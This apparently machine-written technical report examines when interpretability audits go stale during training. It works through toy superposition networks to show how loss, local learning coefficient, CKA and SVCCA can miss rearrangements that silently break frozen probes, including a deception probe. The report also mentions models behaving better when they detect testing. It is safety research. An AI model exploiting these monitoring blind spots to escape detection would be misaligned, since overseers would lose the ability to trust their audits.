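# Monitoring training for phase transitions to decide when interpretability audits must be redone

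## What an interpretability audit assumes and how training can void it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a neural network's internal signals carry, and how the network's parts combine those signals into an output. Developers use it to look for things that behavioural tests can miss, such as a model behaving better because it detects that it is being tested. An interpretability audit is a set of findings from this work that somebody relies on as evidence about a model.

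Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Auditors examine one or a few checkpoints, and any later training can make their findings wrong. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, observes in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that most interpretability researchers look inside a model only at the end of its training. It is hard to say when a commercial model's training ends, since developers often keep adapting the model after release. One idea for keeping an audit current is to watch for abrupt changes during training, called phase transitions, and repeat the audit when one occurs.

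### Features in superposition

For every input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations geometrically. The usual working assumption is that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence and arguments for this picture. It considers three definitions of "feature" and tentatively favours one.

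A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a layer uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, giving them directions that overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features in two dimensions, represented by arrows of length 1 set 120° apart. The reading for each feature is how far the activations extend along its arrow. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Networks commonly apply the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. Even then, the readings are wrong when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings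 before ReLU are ½, ½ and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero. An input with none of the features also gives zero activations, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

Networks can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for two yes-or-no features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is present independently with probability *p*, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2*p*², while storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of *p*. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. For features present in one input out of a hundred, the error from sharing is fifty times smaller.

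### What an audit contains

The simplest tool in an audit is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that reads one property from the activations. Researchers fit it to labelled examples, and it stores a direction and a threshold. A probe for feature 1 in the plane would store the arrow at 0°. A probe can score poorly even when the feature is present. In the one-dimensional case above, a purely linear reading can account for at most half the variation in either feature, although a reading with a ReLU is nearly perfect when the features are rare.

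A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then infer a label for each direction from the inputs that activate it. Claims about circuits instead describe what individual components, such as particular attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text), contribute to a behaviour.

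Anthropic gives a detailed example of such work in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Its researchers trained an SAE on one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They derived further directions for emotions and personality traits by contrasting activations on different texts, and they trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in words. They also steered the model, adding directions to its activations to see how its behaviour changed. In one case, amplifying an entry they labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop hunting for login credentials and refuse the task. The researchers ran these analyses on several early versions of the model, and the system card warns that the behaviours they observed may not fully represent the final model's.

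Such findings hold for the checkpoint that produced them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes probes that monitor a deployed model as "tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries also degrade when moved from one checkpoint to another. A probe is frozen if nobody refits it after the model changes. It is stale if it was right for an earlier checkpoint but no longer reads the current one correctly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes the risk that an updated model may still encode a distinction that the old probe no longer reads reliably.

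### Four kinds of change

A layer's arrangement is the set of features it represents, together with the angles and lengths of their directions. Training can change this arrangement in at least four ways, and the example of three arrows in a plane is simple enough to show how each affects a frozen probe.

(a) All directions rotate together. Suppose the whole pattern turns by 120°. Feature 3 now lies at 0°, where feature 1 used to be. The old probe for feature 1 responds at full strength to feature 3 and, after the ReLU, not at all to feature 1. The network itself works as well as before. Elhage and colleagues explain that some parts of a network have no special set of axes, so one can transform the activations there, undo the transformation in the next set of weights, and obtain an identical model. The residual stream, the main channel between the layers of a language model, is one such part.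 *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows the same symmetry in a small network, whose loss stays exactly the same when all directions rotate together. Repairing the probe takes little effort. Realignment fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, using the same unlabelled inputs for both, and the frozen probe works again.

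(b) The same features move to new angles. Suppose that features 1 and 3 almost never occur together, while features 1 and 2 often do. A better arrangement then puts feature 1 at 0°, feature 2 at 90° and feature 3 at 180°. The model still reads each feature correctly on its own, and features 1 and 2 no longer interfere with each other. The frozen probe for feature 1 still works, but the one for feature 2 now gives 0.87 for its own feature and 0.5 for feature 3, to which it did not respond before. The probe for feature 3 drops to half strength. No linear map can restore the old arrangement exactly, because features 1 and 3 now point in opposite directions and a linear map keeps opposite directions opposite. Such a map would always exist if there were no more features than dimensions and their directions were independent, but superposition removes that guarantee.

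(c) One feature replaces another. Feature 3 disappears and a new feature takes over its direction at 240°. The angles don't change, and the old probe responds as strongly as before, but it now detects the new feature instead of feature 3.

(d) Features appear or vanish. If feature 3 vanishes and nothing takes its place, its probe stops responding, and an observer may conclude that inputs no longer have the property. If a new feature appears at 60°, the old probes read ½, ½ and −1, the same as when features 1 and 2 occur together, so an observer would mistake the new feature for that pair.

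The consequences for dictionaries and circuit claims differ from case to case.

| Change | Dictionary | Circuit claim | What restores the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Common rotation | All entries are off by the same rotation; their labels remain right | Named components can keep their roles; any stored directions need turning | Realignment |
| (b) New angles | Entries mix features that they used to separate | Roles may survive; statements about which features interfere do not | New fitting; realignment may repair part of it |
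| (c) Replacement | Entries still rebuild the activations well, under false labels | The claim names a feature that the components no longer carry | New labels, from fresh inspection of inputs |
| (d) Appearance or loss | Some entries go dead; new features have no entry | The claim is incomplete or describes a mechanism without its feature | A new dictionary and a new search |

In real training these changes probably come mixed, since making room for a new feature may rotate the features near it. A frozen probe's falling score is not enough to tell the changes apart. If a new probe fitted to fresh labels does well, the property is still there and only its direction has moved, which is what Duan usually found after fine-tuning. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through further training on coding tasks and found that refitted probes lost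 accuracy too, though less than a frozen one. The gap between the two does not show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from missing information.

Some findings become outdated without any rearrangement. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual dictionary entries often changed over post-training, so a steering result can stop holding even if every direction stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe algorithms that persist while different parts of the network come to carry them out. They also describe induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed it last time, which later turn into heads that help the model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. An alarm built to detect rearrangements would not be expected to detect these changes, so circuit claims need separate checks.

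### Two senses of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a jump in a system's most stable state as some condition changes smoothly, as when water freezes on cooling past 0 °C. Statistical learning theory has an exact counterpart, which involves a distribution called the Bayesian posterior. This distribution gives every possible setting of a network's weights a probability based on a prior weighting and on how well the setting accounts for the data. Chen and colleagues explain that with few examples, simple settings get higher probability even if they fit less well, and that accuracy matters more as examples are added. At certain critical amounts of data, most of the probability jumps from one region of settings to another. This jump is a phase transition in the strict sense, and it is defined in terms of the number of examples rather than training time.

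In the loose sense, a phase transition is any abrupt change during training. In the small networks that Chen and colleagues trained, the loss often plateaus and then drops suddenly as the feature directions form a new pattern. They call these events dynamical transitions and hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies them. Barez and colleagues use the term even more broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representation that need not be simultaneous or even discontinuous. From here on, "phase transition" means an abrupt change in training, except in passages about the Bayesian kind.

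A phase transition and an internal rearrangement can happen at different times. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Barez and colleagues report that the general mechanism grows gradually during this delay. An auditor who waited for the jump in test performance would therefore begin after most of the mechanism had formed.

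### When to audit again

A full audit requires somebody to train a dictionary, label its entries, assemble contrasting prompts, run steering experiments and read transcripts. Even with much of the pipeline automated, Anthropic's researchers reviewed the most worrying groups of transcripts by hand. Nobody can do this at every checkpoint, so developers need an easy way to tell when the old findings probably no longer hold.

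Waiting for behaviour to change does not protect an audit, because a common rotation leaves behaviour untouched and can still break every probe on the layer. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations made at a single checkpoint cannot account for what changed between two, and they propose comparing the internals of two versions when a measure of behaviour moves past a threshold. In their illustration, a medical assistant that used to recommend urgent care in 90% of emergencies does so in only 20% after an intervention. Their approach suits people who want to explain a visible failure.

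An internal signal can also fail. It may miss a rearrangement, leaving people to trust a deception probe that no longer responds to deception. Or it may go off when nothing the audit depends on has changed, so the developer redoes the work only to confirm the earlier findings. A test of any signal has to count both errors, because an alarm at every checkpoint would catch every change but require a new audit each time. Which error is worse depends on the finding, and a miss matters most where a frozen probe is the only safeguard against some behaviour.

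Researchers can compute three candidate signals without repeating the audit. The training loss is the model's average error on its training task, and a plateau followed by a sudden drop may mark an internal reorganisation. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights can move without appreciably raising the loss, and a shift in it suggests the network has moved to a simpler or more complex solution. Representational similarity scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and SVCCA, measure how similar two checkpoints' activations are on the same inputs and give the result as a single number. In their usual form, all three signals summarise a whole layer or network, whereas most audit findings concern one direction or a handful of components.

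## What each signal can and cannot register in principle

If a signal has the same value for two different internal arrangements of a model, measuring it more carefully will not distinguish them. Many of these blind spots follow from the signals' definitions alone, so one can find them before running an experiment.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Chen and colleagues analysed a network that suits this purpose. Each input contains exactly one of six equally common and equally important features, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into a two-dimensional layer and then rebuilds it. Each feature has an arrow in that layer, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. To rebuild a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow, adds an adjustable constant (a bias) and applies ReLU. The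 loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

The slope of this loss is zero at several regular polygons, and training can stall there. In the square, four features have arrows of length 1 at right angles, and the network rebuilds them perfectly because only one is present at a time. The other two features have no arrow. If the network outputs zero for both, each adds ⅙ (how often it is present) × ⅓ (its average squared strength) to the loss, for a total of 0.111. The pentagon represents five features and has a loss of 0.069. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048, although its arrows overlap more.

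The network can also improve without moving any arrow, by outputting a feature's average value, 1/12, instead of zero when it has no arrow for that feature. In the pentagon this lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.062. Chen and colleagues saw this happen as a separate step in training, after the pentagon had formed. The hidden layer's arrangement stays the same, provided the missing feature's arrow was already at zero, so every probe on that layer works as before and an alarm based on the loss would be false.

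The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not register any rearrangement of the network that leaves the average error unchanged.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a part of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it in terms of volume. Take a setting of the weights, *w*₀, at which the loss has a local minimum. Now consider all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds that minimum by less than a tolerance ε. They fill a volume *V*(ε) in the space of weights, and as ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

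*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant *c* does not depend on ε, and the multiplicity *m* is a whole number. If *m* is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the settings within the tolerance ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of this interval is proportional to ε^½, so the exponent λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼ and λ is ¼. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for *w*² and 0.2 wide for the flatter *w*⁴. When the loss is a sum of such powers of separate weights, their contributions to λ add, so a loss that curves quadratically in all *d* directions has an LLC of *d*/2. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. The multiplicity *m* matters for losses such as *w*₁²*w*₂², where the low-loss region is a cross along both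 axes. Its area shrinks like √ε · log(1/ε), which gives λ = ½ and *m* = 2.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved. In this sense, a higher LLC means a more complex solution.

The pentagon is an example of this count in a network with 18 adjustable numbers: two coordinates for each of six arrows, and six biases. Four independent changes leave the loss unchanged. One is rotating the whole pattern. Two more are changes to the coordinates of the feature without an arrow, since the network still ignores that feature if its arrow is very short. The fourth is varying that feature's bias, as long as it stays negative. The loss curves upwards in the remaining 14 directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In the hexagon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. Chen and colleagues derived the same values.

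The LLC is also 8.5 for the pentagon that outputs the average for its missing feature. That output has to be exactly right and the missing feature's arrow has to stay at zero, so again only the rotation is free. A network with five features in its hidden layer can therefore have the same LLC as one with six.

The LLC also does not register how steep a valley in the loss is. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the loss *aw*₁² + *bw*₂² + *cw*₃², whose LLC is 3/2 for any positive *a*, *b* and *c*. Training could therefore make the model far more sensitive to some of its weights without changing the LLC.

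Lau and colleagues also prove a property that is more serious for an audit: the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the weights that preserves the loss. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a factor between two fixed positive limits, so it can change the constant *c* in the volume law but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues wanted this property because two models that are essentially the same should have the same complexity. However, a probe works only with one particular version of the model, and the LLC does not distinguish between equivalent versions.

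The LLC can still distinguish models that have the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, but their LLCs differed, and runs with lower LLCs had higher test accuracy.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Statistical learning theory connects the two signals through the free energy. For a region of weights around a local minimum with loss *L* and learning coefficient λ, the free energy after *n* training examples is approximately

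*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the Bayesian posterior's probability. As *n* grows, *nL* grows faster than λ log *n*, which produces the jumps described earlier to more accurate and more complex regions.

Among the polygons, the hexagon's loss is 0.0206 lower per example than the pentagon's, but its penalty is larger by 1.5 log *n*. With these two terms alone, the hexagon becomes the better choice at about 450 examples. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior weighting of each region and get 601.

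This formula is the reason to expect the loss to fall and the LLC to rise together. If two arrangements have the same loss and the same λ, these two terms are the same for both at every *n*, and the theory predicts no jump from one to the other. The formula also does not describe ordinary training, which follows gradients instead of sampling from a posterior. Hoogland and colleagues use it as an analogy to motivate their method, and Chen and colleagues had not seen the pentagon turn into the hexagon during training.

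### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate

λ̂ = *n*β ( E[*L*ₙ(*w*)] − *L*ₙ(*w*₀) ), with β = 1/log *n*,

where *L*ₙ is the loss on *n* examples and E is an average over settings *w* near the checkpoint *w*₀. To find these settings, the researcher starts a copy of the model at the checkpoint and lets its weights wander. Each step combines a small move down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards *w*₀ and some random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The researcher records the loss along the way, usually discards the early steps, and compares the average with the loss at the checkpoint. If the loss barely rises, the surroundings are highly degenerate and the estimate is low.

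A short calculation for one weight shows why this recovers the exponent. Suppose the loss is ½*kw*², where *k* is the curvature. If we ignore the pull, the walk visits each value of *w* with a probability proportional to exp(−*n*β · ½*kw*²). A higher *k* makes the valley steeper but keeps the walk closer to the bottom. These two effects cancel, so the average rise in the loss is 1/(2*n*β) whatever the value of *k*. Multiplying by *n*β gives ½, which is the exponent for this loss.

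The pull back towards the checkpoint upsets this cancellation. If its strength is γ, the estimated contribution becomes

½ · *n*β*k* / (*n*β*k* + γ).

For a strongly curved direction this is still close to ½. For a direction in which *n*β*k* equals γ it is only ¼, and for a nearly flat one it is close to zero. So although the LLC itself does not depend on curvature, its estimate can drift because some directions have become steeper or shallower, even if the exponent is constant. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes the related point that one has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

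The estimate also depends on the settings of the random walk. Lau and colleagues found that step size matters most. Steps that are too small give an underestimate, and steps that are too large make the walk unstable. A very strong pull toward the starting point hides the shape of the loss, while a weak one can let the walk escape to a region with lower loss, giving a negative estimate. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some of the square's variants, though the estimates were still in the right order.

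A more basic difficulty is that the local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined only at a local minimum of the loss on the whole data distribution, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually is not one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when they pulled the sampler strongly enough toward the checkpoint, but they consider why this works an open problem. They suggest that the method may be measuring the LLC of a somewhat different loss function, one that has a local minimum at the checkpoint.

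Lau and colleagues accurately recovered the theoretical LLC of deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. No theoretical value is available for ordinary networks, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context and sampler settings. Such comparisons are enough for an alarm, which only has to detect changes in the LLC, but the changes must exceed the noise in the estimates. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates for a small transformer of about 50,000 parameters, the standard deviation averaged 4.2, so a change of 1.5, like the step from the pentagon to the hexagon, would be too small to detect. Estimation can also take a lot of compute. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to estimate the LLC at all checkpoints of a language model with only 3 million parameters, although they later managed with far less by running fewer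 walks.

The LLC also depends on the data. Fine-tuning normally changes the data distribution and therefore the loss function, so the LLC can change before any weights do. Estimating the LLC on the original data avoids this, but a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be at a minimum of the original loss.

### CKA and SVCCA

The similarity scores do not involve the loss, only activations. Let *X* be a table of activations at the first checkpoint, with one row for each input and one column for each dimension of the layer, and let *Y* be the table for the same inputs at the second checkpoint. Before anything else, one subtracts from every column its average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, then define linear CKA as

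CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ).

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *X*ᵀ*X* contains the covariances among the first checkpoint's dimensions, and *Y*ᵀ*X* contains the covariances between the two checkpoints' dimensions, apart from a constant factor that cancels.

Some papers misprint this formula. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), for example, squares both norms in the denominator. Comparing a checkpoint with itself reveals the error, because the result should be 1 but the misprinted formula gives 1/‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖², which depends on the scale of the activations.

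CKA can also be computed by taking the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, then taking the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists. Rotating all activations together leaves every dot product unchanged, and multiplying them all by the same number rescales the list without changing its direction, so CKA cannot detect either change. Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA because it ignores these two operations but responds to other linear maps.

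*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) ignores more. It first reduces each table to its main directions, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of combinations of dimensions, one from each table, that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of these canonical correlations. Canonical correlations do not change under any reversible linear map, so SVCCA ignores such maps too, as long as the first step keeps the same directions.

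*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and canonical correlation measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible readout tasks. In an audit, this corresponds to fitting a new probe at each checkpoint and comparing the outputs, not to reusing a frozen probe. Because the measures average over tasks, one failed probe among hundreds of possible ones will hardly affect the result.

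A low score doesn't prove that anything important has changed, either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. Unequal scaling alone can cause this. For example, a model might represent two independent features, each in its own dimension. At one checkpoint, the first feature has ten times the standard deviation of the second. At the other, the ratio is reversed, and the next layer's weights compensate, so the model's outputs are identical. If the smaller standard deviation is 1, the features' variances are (100, 1) at one checkpoint and (1, 100) at the other, their covariances between checkpoints are (10, 10), and CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. SVCCA gives a score of 0. The larger feature holds 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA's first step drops the smaller one, which leaves a different feature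 at each checkpoint. Without that step, both canonical correlations would be 1.

Raghu and colleagues first remove directions with little variance, because these were mostly noise in the networks they studied. This step could discard features that matter to an audit. A feature that appears in one input out of ten thousand adds very little variance, and a property such as deception may well be that rare in the comparison inputs.

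The scores also depend on the number of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score which is unchanged by any invertible linear map becomes useless once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because it then gives the same result for practically any representation. CKA remains defined but is biased, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that it moves towards its maximum when there are few inputs and many dimensions. For two unrelated layers of pure noise, its expected value is roughly *p*/(*n* + *p*), where *p* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of inputs. With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs this is 0.8, which somebody could easily mistake for stability. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that recording only some of a layer's neurons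 distorts both scores.

CKA has earned its popularity by matching corresponding layers across networks, a much coarser task than deciding whether one probe still works. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different random starting points and used each similarity score to match their layers. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA.

### Rearranging the polygons

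The similarity scores below are illustrations calculated for this report from the geometry of the polygons, not measurements on trained networks. The arrows of a regular polygon add up to zero, so the activations already average to zero. Apart from a constant factor that cancels, each covariance matrix is the sum over features of the product of a feature's arrow at one checkpoint with its arrow at the other. For a polygon with *k* arrows of length 1, the covariance matrix of a single checkpoint is *k*/2 times the identity matrix. The length of the arrows doesn't matter because both scores ignore overall scale. The two dimensions have equal variance, so SVCCA keeps both, and its score is the mean canonical correlation.

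Features 1 to 5 of the pentagon start at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Rotating the pentagon by 90° leaves the loss exactly the same. It also leaves the LLC the same, because a rotation is a smooth and reversible change of the weights. CKA and SVCCA are both 1. Yet a frozen probe for feature 1, which still reads along 0°, now gives 0 for feature 1, 0.95 for feature 5 and 0.59 for feature 4. By symmetry, the other four probes fail in the same way.

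None of the signals can register the change, even in principle, so this is the clearest blind spot. Realignment would repair all five probes, but nothing would prompt anyone to do it.

**Replacing feature 5 with feature 6.** Feature 6, which had no arrow, takes over the one at 288°, and feature 5 loses it. All features are equally common and important, so exchanging two of them changes neither the loss nor the LLC. The similarity scores do change. Four of the five arrows still belong to the same features, so the covariance between the checkpoints is 5/2 times the identity minus the contribution of the arrow at 288°. In the direction of that arrow it is 3/2, and at right angles to it 5/2. Hence

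CKA = (2.5² + 1.5²) / (2.5² + 2.5²) = 8.5/12.5 = 0.68.

The canonical correlations are 2.5/2.5 = 1 and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, with a mean of 0.80.

Here the similarity scores detect something that the loss and the LLC miss, but only if the comparison includes inputs with feature 5 or 6. On inputs that contain only the first four features, the two checkpoints have identical activations, so CKA is 1. Someone who compares checkpoints on ordinary text may likewise miss that a feature for some unusual behaviour has disappeared.

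**Turning the square into a pentagon.** This is a change that Chen and colleagues observed in training. It begins from a square that outputs the average for one of its two missing features, which makes its loss 0.104. The loss then falls to 0.069. They have no theoretical LLC for the square in this network, but they estimate that the LLC rises by about 2. For the similarity scores, suppose that feature 1 stays at 0° and features 2, 3 and 4 move from 90°, 180° and 270° to 72°, 144° and 216°. Feature 5 appears at 288°. Adding up the products of old and new arrows gives the matrix

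| | New horizontal | New vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Old horizontal | 1.809 | −0.588 |
| Old vertical | 1.118 | 1.539 |

The squares of the matrix's entries add up to 7.236. The norms for the square and the pentagon are 2√2 and 2.5√2, so CKA is 7.236 divided by their product, 10, or about 0.724. The singular values of the matrix, which measure how much it stretches space in its two main directions, are 2.176 and 1.581. Dividing them by √(2 × 2.5) gives canonical correlations of 0.97 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.84.

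All the signals respond this time, but the scores are a poor guide to the damage. The probe for feature 3 gives 0.81 for both feature 3 and feature 4, and the probe for feature 4 gives 0.59 for its own feature and 0.95 for the new one. Two of the four probes can therefore no longer identify their features, and CKA is 0.72. When feature 5 was replaced, only one probe in five was wrong, yet CKA was lower, at 0.68. After the rotation, all five probes were wrong and CKA was 1, the highest of the three examples.

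The damage here also depends on the pentagon's orientation. If the pentagon turned a further 27°, the old probes would read between 0.89 and 0.99 for their own features. CKA would still be 0.72, so no CKA threshold could distinguish the two orientations.

**The same change inside a larger layer.** Suppose that the two dimensions belong to a layer whose other dimensions do not change and are uncorrelated with them. Let this unchanged block account for 99% of the squared norm of the covariance matrix at both checkpoints. The contributions to CKA then add up in proportion:

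CKA = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.724 ≈ 0.997.

The probes have the same problem as before. The CKA score is high because of how CKA weights its comparisons. Kornblith and colleagues show that it compares every main direction at one checkpoint with every main direction at the other and weights each comparison by the product of their variances, so a few strong directions can dominate the result. The figure of 0.997 assumes that the changing part keeps the same share throughout. If the block instead has a fixed size and the arrows lengthen from 1 to 1.17, as they do between the square and the pentagon that Chen and colleagues describe, CKA is 0.993.

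SVCCA weights every direction it keeps equally, so its score depends on the number of unchanged dimensions. With twenty unchanged dimensions of equal variance, the mean canonical correlation is (20 + 0.97 + 0.71)/22, about 0.985. If the two changing dimensions were the weakest in the layer and together held less than 1% of the total variance, SVCCA's first step would remove them and the score would be exactly 1.

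A similar difficulty affects the loss and the LLC in a larger model. If the block has its own weights and its own task, its loss and LLC are added to those of the small network. The loss still falls by 0.035 and the LLC still rises by about 2, but these changes are harder to detect among the fluctuations of much larger totals.

If the pentagon already outputs the average for its missing feature, the LLC is 8.5 both before and after the pentagon becomes a hexagon, so someone who relied on the LLC alone would miss the sixth feature. The loss falls from 0.062 to 0.048. With feature 1 fixed at 0°, the same method gives a CKA of 0.77 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.87. Of the five old probes, those for features 4 and 5 now respond more strongly to a different feature than to their own.

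The table compares the signals before and after each change.

| Change | Loss | LLC | CKA | SVCCA | Frozen probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon outputs the average for its missing feature | Falls, 0.069 to 0.062 | Rises, 7 to 8.5 | 1 | 1 | All work |
| Pentagon rotates by 90° | Same | Same | 1 | 1 | All five fail |
| Feature 6 replaces feature 5 | Same | Same | 0.68 | 0.80 | One of five detects the wrong feature |
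| Square becomes pentagon | Falls, 0.104 to 0.069 | Rises by about 2 (estimate) | 0.72 | 0.84 | Two of four no longer identify their feature |
| Square becomes pentagon beside a large unchanged block | Same fall in a larger total | Same rise in a larger total | 0.997 | 0.985 with 20 other dimensions | Same two fail |
| Pentagon that outputs the average becomes hexagon | Falls, 0.062 to 0.048 | Same, 8.5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | Two of five respond most to another feature |

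Combining the signals helps with some of these cases. A change in the loss with a CKA of 1 suggests that the layer may not have been rearranged, and an unchanged loss with a CKA of 0.68 suggests that it has been. No combination helps with the rotation. Detecting it requires comparing the activations or the probe's outputs without first allowing for a rotation.

### Between two checkpoints

A signal can change temporarily during a transition even if its values before and after are equal. For feature 6 to replace feature 5, one arrow must shrink while another grows, and the loss and the LLC may well change along the way before returning to their starting values. A rotation causes no such temporary change, because every angle between 0° and 90° gives the same loss and the same LLC.

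Some gradual changes also barely register. The missing feature in the pentagon can acquire a short arrow without affecting the outputs, because the negative biases suppress its influence. With the arrow lengths that Chen and colleagues give, this arrow can grow to a length of 0.24 in any direction before the outputs change. A probe for feature 1 would then respond to feature 6 up to a fifth as strongly as to feature 1. The loss and the LLC would stay constant throughout, and CKA would fall only to about 0.993.

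Developers can miss a brief change in a signal if they measure it too rarely. They can record the loss at every step, but estimating the LLC requires a separate round of sampling at each saved checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues also smooth their LLC curves before searching for plateaus, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the amount of smoothing and the interval between checkpoints. A brief change in the LLC could fall between checkpoints or be smoothed away.

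CKA and SVCCA compare two checkpoints directly, so they can detect a change after it has happened. After feature 6 has replaced feature 5, the comparison with the audited checkpoint gives 0.68 for as long as the new arrangement lasts. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one loses this advantage, because a slow rearrangement can produce a long series of scores close to 1 while the model moves steadily away from the audited version.

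## Toy networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to check whether an alarm went off when the arrangement changed. Elhage and colleagues got around this in 2022 with a toy network that receives its features directly. Each number in the input *x* is the strength of one feature. The network compresses *x* into a shorter list of activations, *Wx*, and then tries to rebuild the input:

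*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, so researchers can read every feature's direction from the weights at any step of training. They can also choose how rare the features are and how heavily an error in each one counts towards the loss.

Elhage and colleagues saw the loss plateau and then drop suddenly as the arrangement of features changed. If all rearrangements looked like this, monitoring the loss would be enough to detect them.

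### From three features to five

The polygons described earlier come from Chen and colleagues' version of this network, which has six features in two dimensions. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps down the slope of the loss, each calculated from a few examples. In one set of runs, each run started from a square with a little random noise added to the weights and made 4,500 passes through 1,000 training examples. They chose this start so that the network would go through high-loss patterns early on. In a second set, 400 runs started from settings drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples. They recorded the loss and estimated the LLC during training.

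Training repeatedly stalled near regular polygons or incomplete squares. One sequence begins with arrows at three corners of a square. The network has no working arrow for the other three features, so it outputs the average for two of them and zero for the third. The table follows this sequence and adds the hexagon, which no run reached from the pentagon. The losses come from Chen and colleagues' formula. The probe counts follow from the geometry if feature 1 stays at 0°, and they refer to probes fitted in the row above.

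| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss | Theoretical LLC | Old probes that still identify their feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three corners of a square | 3 | 0.15278 | No exact value | |
| Square | 4 | 0.10417 | No exact value | 3 of 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.06874 | 7 | 2 of 4 |
| Pentagon that outputs the average for its missing feature | 5 | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |

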